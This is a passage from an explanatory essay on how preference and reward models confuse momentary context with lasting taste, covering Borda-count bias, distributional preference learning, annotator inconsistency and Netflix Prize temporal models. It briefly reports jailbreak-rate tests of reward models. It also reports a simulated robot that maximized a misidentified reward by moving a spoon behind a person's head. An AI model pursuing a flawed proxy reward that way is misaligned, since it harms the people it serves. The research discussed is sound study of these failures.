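With these numbers, a learner can find out more about Ruth's lasting taste from one choice on each of two evenings than from a thousand choices on one evening. The thousand choices measure very precisely what she wanted that night, but that may differ from her lasting taste.

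The figure for ten evenings doesn't depend on the assumed split between session effects and error, because taking one choice per session reduces both equally. The figure for a single evening could be anywhere from .27, if the whole .73 came from the session, to .79, if it all came from error. A designer who wants to know how far to trust one busy evening therefore has to measure the split by collecting several choices in each of several sessions.

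The sessions also have to be independent. Ten evenings in the same December share a season, and ten evenings in the same week may share a deadline. If the session effects on any two of the ten evenings correlate at .5, the reliability falls from .79 to .46. A learner that treats ten December evenings as independent will overestimate the strength of the evidence that Ruth loves holiday music.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

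Observing choices on different occasions helps only if the circumstance that matters changes between them. If Ruth's friend came to every dinner for a year, we would learn very little from Ruth's orders about what she likes when she eats alone.

Recording the context can solve the problem. If the app stores the number of diners, the assistant can look at the December meals that Ruth ate alone. If only the guests have changed, she should order lamb at 73 percent of those meals, and if her taste has changed, at 37 percent. But people choose many of their own contexts. Harry and Feng raise this problem for Reddit, where a person's tendencies may influence which communities they join. Ruth may have started inviting vegetarian friends because she was losing interest in meat. The guest list would then be partly a sign of the change and not an independent cause of her orders.

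A change that Ruth did not choose avoids this complication. If the restaurant runs out of lamb for a month, her orders will change for a known reason, and her first orders after lamb returns will show whether the old taste survived. Researchers can also create such changes at random. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that randomly altered people's opportunities and then examined their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people whose preferences were already changing sought out the new opportunities. A music service could test for true state dependence by giving jazz to a random half of its listeners and comparing what the two halves choose months later.

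The easiest solution is often to ask the person. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues added one sentence stating how a simulated user's preference had changed, and the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 percentage points. Giving those models only the relevant conversations instead of the full history had not helped. The added sentence was certain to be true because the user was simulated, whereas a hungry person may mispredict what she will want on Saturday. Her answers to questions about the occasion, such as "Was that order for you?", should be more reliable than her predictions of her future tastes, because she already knows the answer.

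### Building the bias into the model

A learner can also replace the assumption that people choose sensibly with a specific account of how they go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person multiplies the value of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which feels like $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. They will plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when the day comes.

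Evans and colleagues simulated people walking through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. Some don't foresee their own weakness, so they set out for a vegetarian cafe, pass a donut shop and go in. Others foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers modeled both ways of choosing in a computer program, then used it to infer which combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience could have produced an observed route.

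In one test, the person ate at the donut shop twice and took the longer route to the vegetarian cafe once. A standard model infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as random. The model with temptation gave a .59 probability that she prefers the cafe, since the detour could be a way to avoid a donut shop she finds hard to resist. The researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent also concluded that she preferred the cafe.

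That 54 percent is too close to an even split to be strong support, and the participants were guessing about a fictional person who has no true preference to check against. The .59 also depends on how much random behavior the model allows. It rose when the researchers assumed in advance that highly random behavior was less likely. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the answer comes partly from the walks and partly from the assumptions. The model makes those assumptions explicit, so others can dispute or test them. The model's output can also show uncertainty, for instance about whether the walker knew that a noodle shop on the longer route was closed.

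In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues at Aalto University and the University of Exeter studied a different influence on choice, the other options on offer. In their example, people choose between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, and 30 percent choose London. If the organizer adds the same London trip without coffee, the share choosing London *with* coffee may rise to 40 percent. The Bradley–Terry model can't produce this rise, because in that model a new option can only take choices away from the others.

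Their model keeps each person's preferences fixed and attributes the distortion to perception. A person has only a rough impression of how good each option is overall and of which option is better on each feature, and combines the two to pick the option that seems best. The researchers compared it with the Bradley–Terry model and with a "linear context" model, which learns from data how the available options change the weight of each feature, without a theory of perception. They also combined their model with the linear one.

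One of their four datasets contains choices about which of two voting districts looks more compact. It also includes rankings of six sets of districts, which the original researchers collected separately. The team could therefore check both how well each model predicted unseen choices and how well its scores matched the rankings:

| Model | Prediction error on unseen choices (lower is better) | Agreement with separate rankings (1 = same order, 0 = unrelated) |
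|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | .16 |
| Linear context | 3,305 | .29 |
| Perception | 3,371 | .62 |
| Combination | 3,276 | .53 |

The linear model predicted choices better than the perception model but agreed far less with the rankings. A model can therefore predict choices well but estimate the preferences behind them poorly. The evidence is limited, however, because there were only six sets of rankings and the researchers refitted the models with extra constraints for the ranking test. For their own models, they used their knowledge of how people perceive options to set these constraints. On a dataset about cars, the linear model predicted best of all. The data also do not follow people across weeks or seasons, so they show how to remove the influence of the menu but not of a mood or a deadline.

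### Is good prediction enough?

If a recommender only has to predict the next choice, it mostly doesn't need to model why people choose, as long as conditions are familiar. While the friend keeps coming to half of Ruth's dinners, a model built on the false assumption that she no longer likes lamb will predict her orders as well as one that accounts for the friend. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can predict behavior perfectly without any information about what the person wants.

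One model's predictions become wrong when conditions change. If the friend moves away in January, the model will keep predicting that Ruth orders lamb 37 percent of the time, but she will go back to ordering it 73 percent of the time. The designer could not have foreseen this error from the December orders.

Heckman tested his model by using his estimates from 1968–70 to forecast the women's employment from 1971 to 1973. His full model forecast movements in and out of work better than an earlier one that treated the differences between women as permanent and ignored the effect of recent work. A model that used past employment as a substitute for lasting differences did very badly, worse even than a model that left out both. The wrong account of why people kept working led to poor forecasts even though conditions had changed only by the passing of a few years.

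The usual way of testing a model can hide this weakness. Developers often set aside a random tenth of the choices and check whether the model predicts them, but that tenth contains the same mix of guests, deadlines and seasons as the rest, so both accounts of Ruth's December would pass. A harder test sets aside whole contexts. For example, developers could fit the model to Ruth's dinners with guests and check whether it predicts what she orders alone, or fit it to her choices from January to November and check whether it predicts December.

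## What does a reward model learn when the context is left out?

Suppose a music service asks its listeners to choose between a holiday playlist and an ordinary one, and trains a reward model on their answers. The holiday playlist wins 90 percent of the comparisons in December and 10 percent in every other month. The service asks most of its questions over the holidays, so 70 percent of the data comes from December. If the data doesn't include the date, the model can learn only the pooled rate:

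0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The Bradley–Terry model turns 66 percent into a higher score for the holiday playlist, and a system that plays whatever scores higher will play holiday music in July. If every month counts equally, listeners prefer the holiday playlist only about 17 percent of the time:

(1 × 0.9 + 11 × 0.1) / 12 ≈ 0.17

The data overrepresents December and leaves out the date. The service could correct the first problem by giving every month the same weight. The model would then favor the ordinary playlist all year and match listeners' choices 83 percent of the time, but it would still be wrong for most listeners every December. A model given the date could switch playlists in December and match 90 percent of choices.

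The calculation applies to requests such as "play something cheerful", whose wording gives the model no clue to the season.

### Ranking by Borda count

With only two options, a reward model trained without the context gives the higher score to whichever option was chosen more often in the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with more options, standard preference learning ranks them by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison, taken over all the other options and all the hidden contexts in the data. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each option any score.

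Training raises an option's score when the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score when the model predicts too many. The scores stop changing when the predicted number of wins matches the actual number for every option. In the Bradley–Terry model, an option with a higher score always has more predicted wins against the same alternatives, so the final scores rank the options by their actual wins.

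*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest score although most people prefer blue to red. If green were not an option, blue would beat red 3 to 2. The arithmetic is the same if the five people are five of Ruth's evenings, so a model could misjudge her usual favorite because of an option she never ranks first.

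Borda count tends to favor responses that are acceptable in many comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that such a response can score highly even when another has stronger support in a direct comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which counts situational factors among the hidden contexts, suggests that this is one reason some assistants feel like "the safe average". Developers may attribute that blandness to safety training when part of it comes from Borda count.

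Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to direct preference optimization, the method that skips the separate reward model. They illustrate the pull toward the middle with summaries for three equally common types of user. The same numbers can describe three equally common kinds of week for Ruth:

| | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
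|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Deadline week | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary week | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium answers have the lowest average value. But if Ruth's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula within each week, medium beats short and long each about 50.3 percent of the time, so it gets the highest Borda count. She would get medium answers every week, although she strongly prefers something else in two weeks out of three. The margin is so small that a slight change in the numbers would reverse it.

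The mix of alternatives in the data also affects the learned ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent reverses the learned order of the other two, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. A service that offers different songs in December may therefore learn a different ranking of the songs it offers all year, even if listeners' opinions of those songs stay the same.

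### How the strength of a preference gets lost

Suppose option A is better than B by 1 point in 60 percent of contexts and worse by 10 points in the other 40 percent. If people always choose the better option, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Its average advantage is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so B is much better on average. A choice between two options counts the same whether the person cares a little or a lot.

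Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the money. A reward model trained on all users' comparisons learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

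Inconsistent choices can preserve some of the lost information. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula in every context, they choose A 73 percent of the time when it is better by 1 and almost never when it is worse by 10. They then choose A in 44 percent of all comparisons, and the model correctly prefers B. But this works only while the differences are small enough that people sometimes choose the worse option. If A is better by 3 instead of 1, people choose it 95 percent of the time in those contexts and 57 percent of the time overall. The model prefers A again, although A is worse by 2.2 points on average.

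Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the worst-case loss when users have different preferences. In their model, each option has a value between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how decisively people choose. With β = 5, a person picks a perfect option over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time. At that β, if each person contributes only one comparison, every learning method has some population for which it achieves at most about 40 percent of the best possible average value. With the standard training method, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to β, and it can grow exponentially when training also keeps the new model close to the original, as developers usually require. These limits are for the least favorable populations, so they don't measure how much value a typical assistant loses.

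Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context disturbs every option independently and in the same way, apart from some unusual kinds of disturbance. This would cover a tired listener who misjudges all songs by similar random amounts, but not December, which raises the value of holiday music and does not affect most other music. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda result for pairs on which the hidden contexts agree. If Ruth prefers a correct answer to a wrong one in every season and mood, leaving out the season and mood cannot reverse that ranking.

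Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that learns from comparisons without their context can always rank options by their average value. But Shirali and colleagues showed that just knowing which two comparisons came from the same user allows an approximate correction. The equivalent for moods and deadlines would be to know which comparisons came from the same session, which most services could record without asking users how they feel.

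### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, which gives each option a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and assumes that a choice compares one random draw for each:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The other version, called categorical, learns the probability of each score on a fixed scale. In both, the developer can treat a wide range as a warning that something missing from the data affects how people value the option.

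The method needs many overlapping comparisons because a single percentage can fit different combinations of mean advantage and spread. The holiday playlist's 66 percent fits a mean advantage of 0.41 with a combined spread of 1 and a mean advantage of 4.1 with a combined spread of 10 equally well.

In a simulated test, options had average values from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 had the same value in two equally common contexts, while the rest were worth double their average in one context and nothing in the other. Standard learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option with an average value of 0.9 equally with one worth 0.4. Distributional preference learning correctly gave wide ranges of value to the options above 0.8.

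The researchers then tried the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. In half the data, people had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half, the less harmful one. When a model is trained on both halves without a record of which instruction people were following, the instruction is a hidden context. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The researchers also checked how often each model's scores matched people's choices of the more helpful response to harmless prompts.

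| Method | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

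Learning a range of scores for each response did not reduce jailbreaks by itself. Both versions did worse than the standard model until the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its range (the 1st percentile) instead of at its average. This cautious scoring works because a helpful but dangerous answer has a wide range with a very low bottom end.

Scoring by the worst case makes sense when that case is a harmful answer, but it is much less suitable for matters of taste. It would count against a playlist of holiday music even on Christmas Eve, because many people dislike that music in July. The range of scores shows that listeners' opinions vary, but not that they vary by month.

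The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores the recorded information explains. In the first version, this share was .89 for the helpfulness data, .77 for the harmlessness data and .53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, the shares were .63, .53 and .41. Both versions detected the mixture, since the combined data had the lowest share in each. But the figures are useful mainly for comparing datasets within the same version, because .53 was the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other.

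The experiment shows that leaving out a context can distort a reward model trained on real human choices. The omitted context was the instruction given to the people who made the choices, not their mood or the time of year. Siththaranjan and colleagues name the day of the week and the month as possible hidden contexts but test neither. It is an inference from the theorem that a season or a deadline distorts reward models in the same way. The inference is strong about the direction of the error, but the size of the error depends on how unevenly the data covers the seasons and how much people's choices change between them.

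### Did inconsistent annotators distort harm ratings?

The people who supply the judgments may also be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the judgments used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training assistants, don't express a settled preference. They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes whether the majority judges a prompt harmful in 18.6 percent of cases, and moves the average rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

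Ghafouri and colleagues' clearest evidence of unstable judgments comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points differently. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected preferences people had constructed on the spot, in Slovic's sense. The cases show that people would rate some answers differently on another occasion, but not how common this is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent.

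The two headline figures come from a different dataset and a different measure. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not measure whether people repeated their answers. Instead, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

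inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

A person scores high on this measure by rating prompts on the same theme very differently. But Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately built the dataset from prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. Five prompts about self-harm, for example, might range from a question about warning signs to a request for instructions. Someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 is distinguishing carefully between them, while someone who rates them all 90 is reacting to the theme. If the two people's ratings of other prompts vary by similar amounts, the careful person is classified as less consistent.

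The supposedly inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the data more permissive. But these annotators may consistently believe that a sensitive topic is not harmful in itself. They would then rate the mild prompts low and the severe ones high, which would produce both a lower average and a larger variance.

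These annotators differ in their values. Li, Mire and colleagues found that people with more experience of abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. Traits like these barely predicted inconsistency in the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, which counts against the idea that removing inconsistent annotators removes a particular demographic group. The removed annotators could still hold different values from the rest, however, because the traits also explained only 2 percent of the variation in harm ratings, or 7 percent when combined with one another.

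The headline figure of 13 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The published figure of 18.7 percent appears to be the sum of the two, 28 prompts. Dropping the inconsistent annotators would then have changed 17 prompts, or 11.3 percent.

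Some of those 17 might also have changed with any smaller group, since the researchers compared each half with the full group but not with a random half. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary requests, because 64 percent of the prompts came from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change a verdict.

A second analysis of PluriHarms comes closer to testing consistency. It compares three pairs of prompts that, in the researchers' judgment, ask for the same thing in different words. People rated the two versions more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent of cases. But one pair asks how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and only one of the prompts mentions ignoring alarms. People rated that prompt 80 on average and the other 65. Many of them may therefore have seen a real difference between the two requests.

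The evidence therefore shows that the ratings are unstable and that two groups of annotators differ in strictness. It is an inference that momentary judgments caused this difference, and a difference in values would explain the data about equally well. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again a month later would help separate the two explanations. None of this work involved training a reward model on the filtered ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether doing so would improve one.

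### Rewarding an incidental feature

A reward model can also go wrong by using information it does have. In *causal confusion*, it learns to reward something that merely accompanied what people wanted. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated robots. They defined a true reward for each task, used it to generate 52,326 comparisons, and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

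| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so moving it backward, toward the head, also brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward the backward movement, and this reward ranked almost every test comparison correctly. But a robot trained to maximize it kept going and moved the spoon behind the person's head, which the learned reward rated above successful feeding.

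Removing irrelevant features from the input greatly improved performance on the reaching task. Hiding relevant features or adding errors to the comparisons could make the problem worse. Because Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, they could show the distortion directly, which is rarely possible with people. But simulated comparisons don't vary with mood or season, and controlling a robot arm is very different from assisting people.

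The same thing could happen with holiday music. If most of the data comes from December, songs with sleigh bells win often, and a reward model might learn that bells make a song better. It would predict December's choices very well, but if developers used its scores to train a system that composes music, that system might add bells to everything. This prediction is based on Tien and colleagues' mechanism, but they did not observe it.

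### Do reward models respond sensibly to a user's state?

If leaving out the context causes these errors, describing the user's state in the prompt might fix them. Harry and colleagues tested how such a description affects the scores from three existing reward models. They had GPT-4o answer 127 questions, mostly about opinions and everyday moral dilemmas, without any information about the user. Each reward model then scored the same answers seven times, once with no description and once with each of six psychological profiles drawn from the Chameleon data. One profile described an anxious person with little confidence, and another described an ambitious, assertive person.

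Adding the anxious profile raised the average score from the reward model ArmoRM by 0.76 standard deviations, but lowered DeBERTa's by 1.08 and Skywork's by 1.12. Harry and colleagues conclude that reward models treat vulnerable users in opposite and arbitrary ways, so how an assistant treats these users depends on which reward model its developers choose.

The full results suggest that the models reacted mostly to the presence of a profile and much less to its description of the person. With every profile, ArmoRM gave higher scores, by 0.31 to 0.77 standard deviations, and the other two models gave lower scores. Skywork's reductions ranged only from 1.02 to 1.12 standard deviations. A useful control would be a neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the user's city.

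A lower score may also be justified. Harry and colleagues want assistants to adapt to the user's state, but they also want an answer's score to stay the same whatever that state is. These aims conflict if the score is supposed to measure how well an answer suits the user. GPT-4o wrote its answers without seeing the profiles, so an answer that ignores a user's obvious anxiety could reasonably lose points once the prompt describes that anxiety.

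The scores are also hard to compare across user profiles, because the comparisons used in training determine only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every answer for anxious users would not give an assistant a reason to prefer one answer over another. The experiment shows that a profile changes the scores, in opposite directions for different models. The inference that training on those scores would make assistants favor or neglect vulnerable users doesn't follow from a change in the general level. Researchers could test it by having each model score a reassuring answer and a brisk answer to the same question, and checking whether the user's state changes which one scores higher.

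## How do recommender systems separate lasting taste from passing interest?

A reward model trained without dates cannot learn that a preference holds only in December. Recommender systems usually have the dates, because services log when each rating, click or play happened. One of the most closely studied attempts to use them came out of the Netflix Prize, a contest that ended in 2009. Netflix released about 100 million dated star ratings of 17,770 films, collected from some 480,000 customers over about six years, and asked contestants to predict ratings it had held back. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) describes timeSVD++, a model that became part of the winning entry.

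The model builds on *matrix factorization*, which describes each film and each viewer with a short list of numbers called factors. One factor might measure how much comedy a film contains, and the viewer's matching number measures how much she likes comedy. Nobody labels the factors, and training searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings. To predict a new rating, the model multiplies each of the film's numbers by the viewer's matching number and adds the products. If a film has 1 for comedy and −0.5 for action, and Ruth has 0.6 and 0.4, the match is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 stars.

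Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with this match, since some films are popular with everyone and some people rate generously. The full prediction is therefore

predicted rating = μ + b_i + b_u + match

where μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far film i lies above or below it, and b_u is the same for viewer u. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, and a critical viewer gives 0.3 less than most people, so the starting point is 3.9. If Ruth is that critical and her tastes match the film as above, the model predicts 4.3.

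### A fixed level, a slow trend and a single day

Koren let the viewer's part change over time:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_{u,t}

Here b_u is Ruth's fixed level, dev_u(t) measures how far day t is from the average date of her ratings, with a minus sign for earlier days, and α_u is how fast she is becoming more generous or more critical. Koren raised the number of days to the power 0.4, which flattens the trend, so that a distance of 100 days counts as 6.3 and 1,000 days as only 15.8. The last term, b_{u,t}, is a separate number for each day Ruth rated anything.

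In the psychologists' terms, the fixed level and the trend together make up a stable level that can change over time, and the one-day term is the effect of the occasion. Koren suggests that this term may reflect a mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account.

All three terms describe how generously Ruth rates. They raise or lower her predicted ratings for every film by the same amount, so they cannot change which film the model recommends to her. Koren also gave each of Ruth's taste factors its own level, trend and one-day effect, and these can change the recommendation.

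### Why a one-day term helps on other days

The model cannot estimate Ruth's one-day effect for a date on which she has not yet rated anything, so it sets the effect to zero. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) says people often asked him what use such a term could be, and he answers that it works as "a kind of data cleaning".

Suppose Ruth rates one film on each of nine ordinary days, always at her usual level. On a tenth day, in a wonderful mood, she rates ten films, each one star too high. A model without the one-day term averages all 19 ratings and puts her level 10/19, or 0.53 stars, too high for every future day. A model with the term can fit the good day's ratings either by raising her level or by giving that day its own adjustment. Training penalizes large adjustments, usually by their squares, so it favors small ones that still fit the ratings. Raising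 her level would worsen the fit on the nine ordinary days. If the penalty is the square of each one-day term, the best solution puts her level only 0.17 stars too high and assigns 0.76 stars to the good day.

The penalty also determines how much a busy day counts. When it is very small, each day has about the same influence on the lasting level, however many films Ruth rated that day. Ten clicks in one evening are then weaker evidence of lasting taste than one click on each of ten evenings, as discussed earlier. When the penalty is very large, the one-day terms shrink to zero and each rating counts equally again.

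Koren measured accuracy by the root mean squared error: square the difference between each predicted and actual rating, take the average, and take its square root. The models in this table ignore individual taste altogether:

| What the model includes | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed levels for viewers and films | .9799 |
| … and changes in each film's popularity | .9771 |
| … and a trend for each viewer | .9731 |
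| … and a one-day effect for each viewer | .9605 |
| … and changes in how strongly a viewer responds to a film's popularity | .9555 |

The one-day effect reduced the error by .0126, about three times as much as the trend did. Replacing the straight trend with a flexible curve lowered the error from .9731 to .9714 before Koren added the one-day effect, but only from .9605 to .9603 afterwards. Some of the apparent gradual change in a viewer was therefore probably a series of unusual days.

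Adding taste factors lowers the errors. With 200 factors, the model without time terms had an error of .8911 and timeSVD++ had .8799. Even with only 10 factors, timeSVD++ (.8971) beat plain matrix factorization with 200 (.9009). These small differences matter because the entire contest took place within a narrow range, from the .9514 error of Netflix's own system to the grand prize target of .8563.

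It is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping momentary effects out of the lasting terms. Netflix held back each customer's last nine ratings, split them at random into three parts, and gave contestants the ratings in one part. A test rating could therefore fall on the same day as a training rating, in which case the one-day term predicts it directly. Koren notes that many test ratings fall on days with no other rating by the same customer, but he gives a single error figure for all test ratings.

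The one-day terms seem to have mattered much more for generosity than for taste. A version with 200 factors but no one-day effects on taste had an error of .8814, compared with .8799 for the version with them, although the two also differed in other ways. Perhaps people's taste in films varies little from day to day, or a handful of ratings may be too few to estimate a day's taste across 200 factors.

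Koren also tried giving less weight to older ratings. Predictions were most accurate when older ratings kept their full weight, even though customers changed over the years. Many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped identify which films appeal to the same people.

### How many films did she rate that day?

The largest improvement came from the number of films a customer rated on the same day, which seems to have little to do with taste. Another group in the winning team noticed that ratings depend on this number. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) report in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that customers usually rated one or two films in a day. But the average customer gave about 200 ratings on about 40 days, or about five a day, so customers must have rated many films on some days.

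Koren gave each film a separate adjustment for quiet days, busy days and several levels in between. This cut the error of the model without taste factors from .9555 to .9278, a bigger reduction than all the terms in the table achieved together. The model was then more accurate than Netflix's own system, even though it had no information about anyone's taste.

Koren thinks that when people rate fifty films in a row, their ratings differ because they choose different films to rate, not because they are in a different mood. Someone who rates a film right after watching it does so whether or not she liked it, while someone who rates many films from memory picks the ones she remembers. The people who rate a popular classic from memory are therefore mostly those who loved it, since the others have forgotten it. For a notoriously bad film, they are mostly those who hated it.

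Two observations support Koren's explanation. First, the adjustment worked when applied to films but not when applied to viewers. If busy days simply made people more generous, we would expect it to work for viewers too. Second, most of the benefit disappeared in models that already accounted for the viewer's taste. In a model that predicts from a viewer's ratings of similar films, the adjustment lowered the error only from .8885 to .8870. Koren still calls his explanation a hypothesis that needs further testing.

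If he is right, the occasion can distort the data without changing what anyone wants. Ruth may have the same opinion of each film on a busy evening as on a quiet one, but record her opinions of different films. A one-day term for her mood would not correct this.

### Predicting the next click in a session

Clicks arrive much faster than film ratings, and a person's purpose can change completely from one evening to the next. *Session-based* models therefore predict the next item from the items so far in the current session. A typical one uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers as a running summary. After each click, it keeps part of the summary, replaces the rest, and scores every item that might come next. If Ruth has just looked at a tent and a sleeping bag, it might give a camping stove a high score. The model needs no earlier history, so it also works for first-time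 visitors.

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Long and Short-Term Interests for Recommendation*, credit GRU4Rec as the first system to apply recurrent networks to sessions. They compared it with other models on nine days of clicks from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores an item the person clicked above one she did not, so guessing gives .5. GRU4Rec reached .8635, while two models that ignore the order of clicks reached .7128 and .7483. Order is informative partly because people often browse similar items in a row; over 31 percent of items belonged to the same category as the item before.

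A model that uses only the current session starts each new session knowing nothing about the user. If Ruth has bought cookbooks for years but spends Monday evening looking for a tent, the model cannot use those earlier purchases to recommend a cookbook on Tuesday. Designers therefore combine a short-term component with a long-term one, but click data do not show whether a given click came from a passing interest or a lasting taste. When both components are trained only on the accuracy of the final prediction, either can end up learning what the other was meant to capture.

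### Two encoders and their stand-ins

Zheng and colleagues proposed a system that separates lasting taste from passing interest using two *encoders*, networks that turn a history of clicks into a list of numbers. The long-term encoder takes a weighted average of all the items in the history, with weights that depend on the user. The short-term encoder first passes the items through a recurrent network, so their order matters.

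Nobody can label a person's true long-term interest, so the researchers used stand-ins as training targets. They represented each item as a list of numbers and averaged these lists over the person's entire history to get the long-term stand-in. The short-term stand-in averages only the last few items, three on Taobao and five on the video platform Kuaishou.

A *contrastive loss* then pushes each encoder's output toward its own stand-in. For the long-term output, the version used on Taobao is

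penalty = max(distance to long-term stand-in − distance to short-term stand-in + m, 0)

where m is a required margin. With a margin of 1, an output at a distance of 2 from its own stand-in and 2.5 from the other gets a penalty of 0.5. The penalty disappears once the output is closer to its own stand-in by at least the margin. Training applies the same rule to the short-term output, and also the other way round, so that each stand-in has to lie closer to the matching output. It does not force the two outputs to differ, because someone who only ever buys clothes has much the same interest in the long and the short term.

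Finally, the system mixes the two outputs:

combined interest = α · long-term + (1 − α) · short-term

For each prediction, another network uses the user's history and the item in question to compute α, the weight from 0 to 1 on long-term interests. If someone with a long-standing interest in sports has recently been browsing books, α might be low for another book but high for a bicycle.

| Model | AUC on Taobao | AUC on Kuaishou |
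|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | .8635 | .8156 |
| SLi-Rec, an earlier model with two parts | .8664 | .7978 |
| SURGE, the best earlier model | .8906 | .8525 |
| Zheng and colleagues | .8953 | .8563 |

The new system improved on SURGE, which does not separate the two kinds of interest, by about .004 on both datasets. SLi-Rec, which has two parts but no stand-ins, did worse than GRU4Rec on Kuaishou, so having a part called "long-term" is evidently not enough to improve predictions. In the new system, α averaged .34 for clicks on Taobao and .25 on Kuaishou, so the mixture leaned toward the short-term part.

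### Interests that return

None of these models has a separate component for recurring interests. Koren tried adding periodic terms on the Netflix data, giving each film an adjustment for the time of year and each viewer one for the day of the week. He left them out because they didn't noticeably improve predictions.

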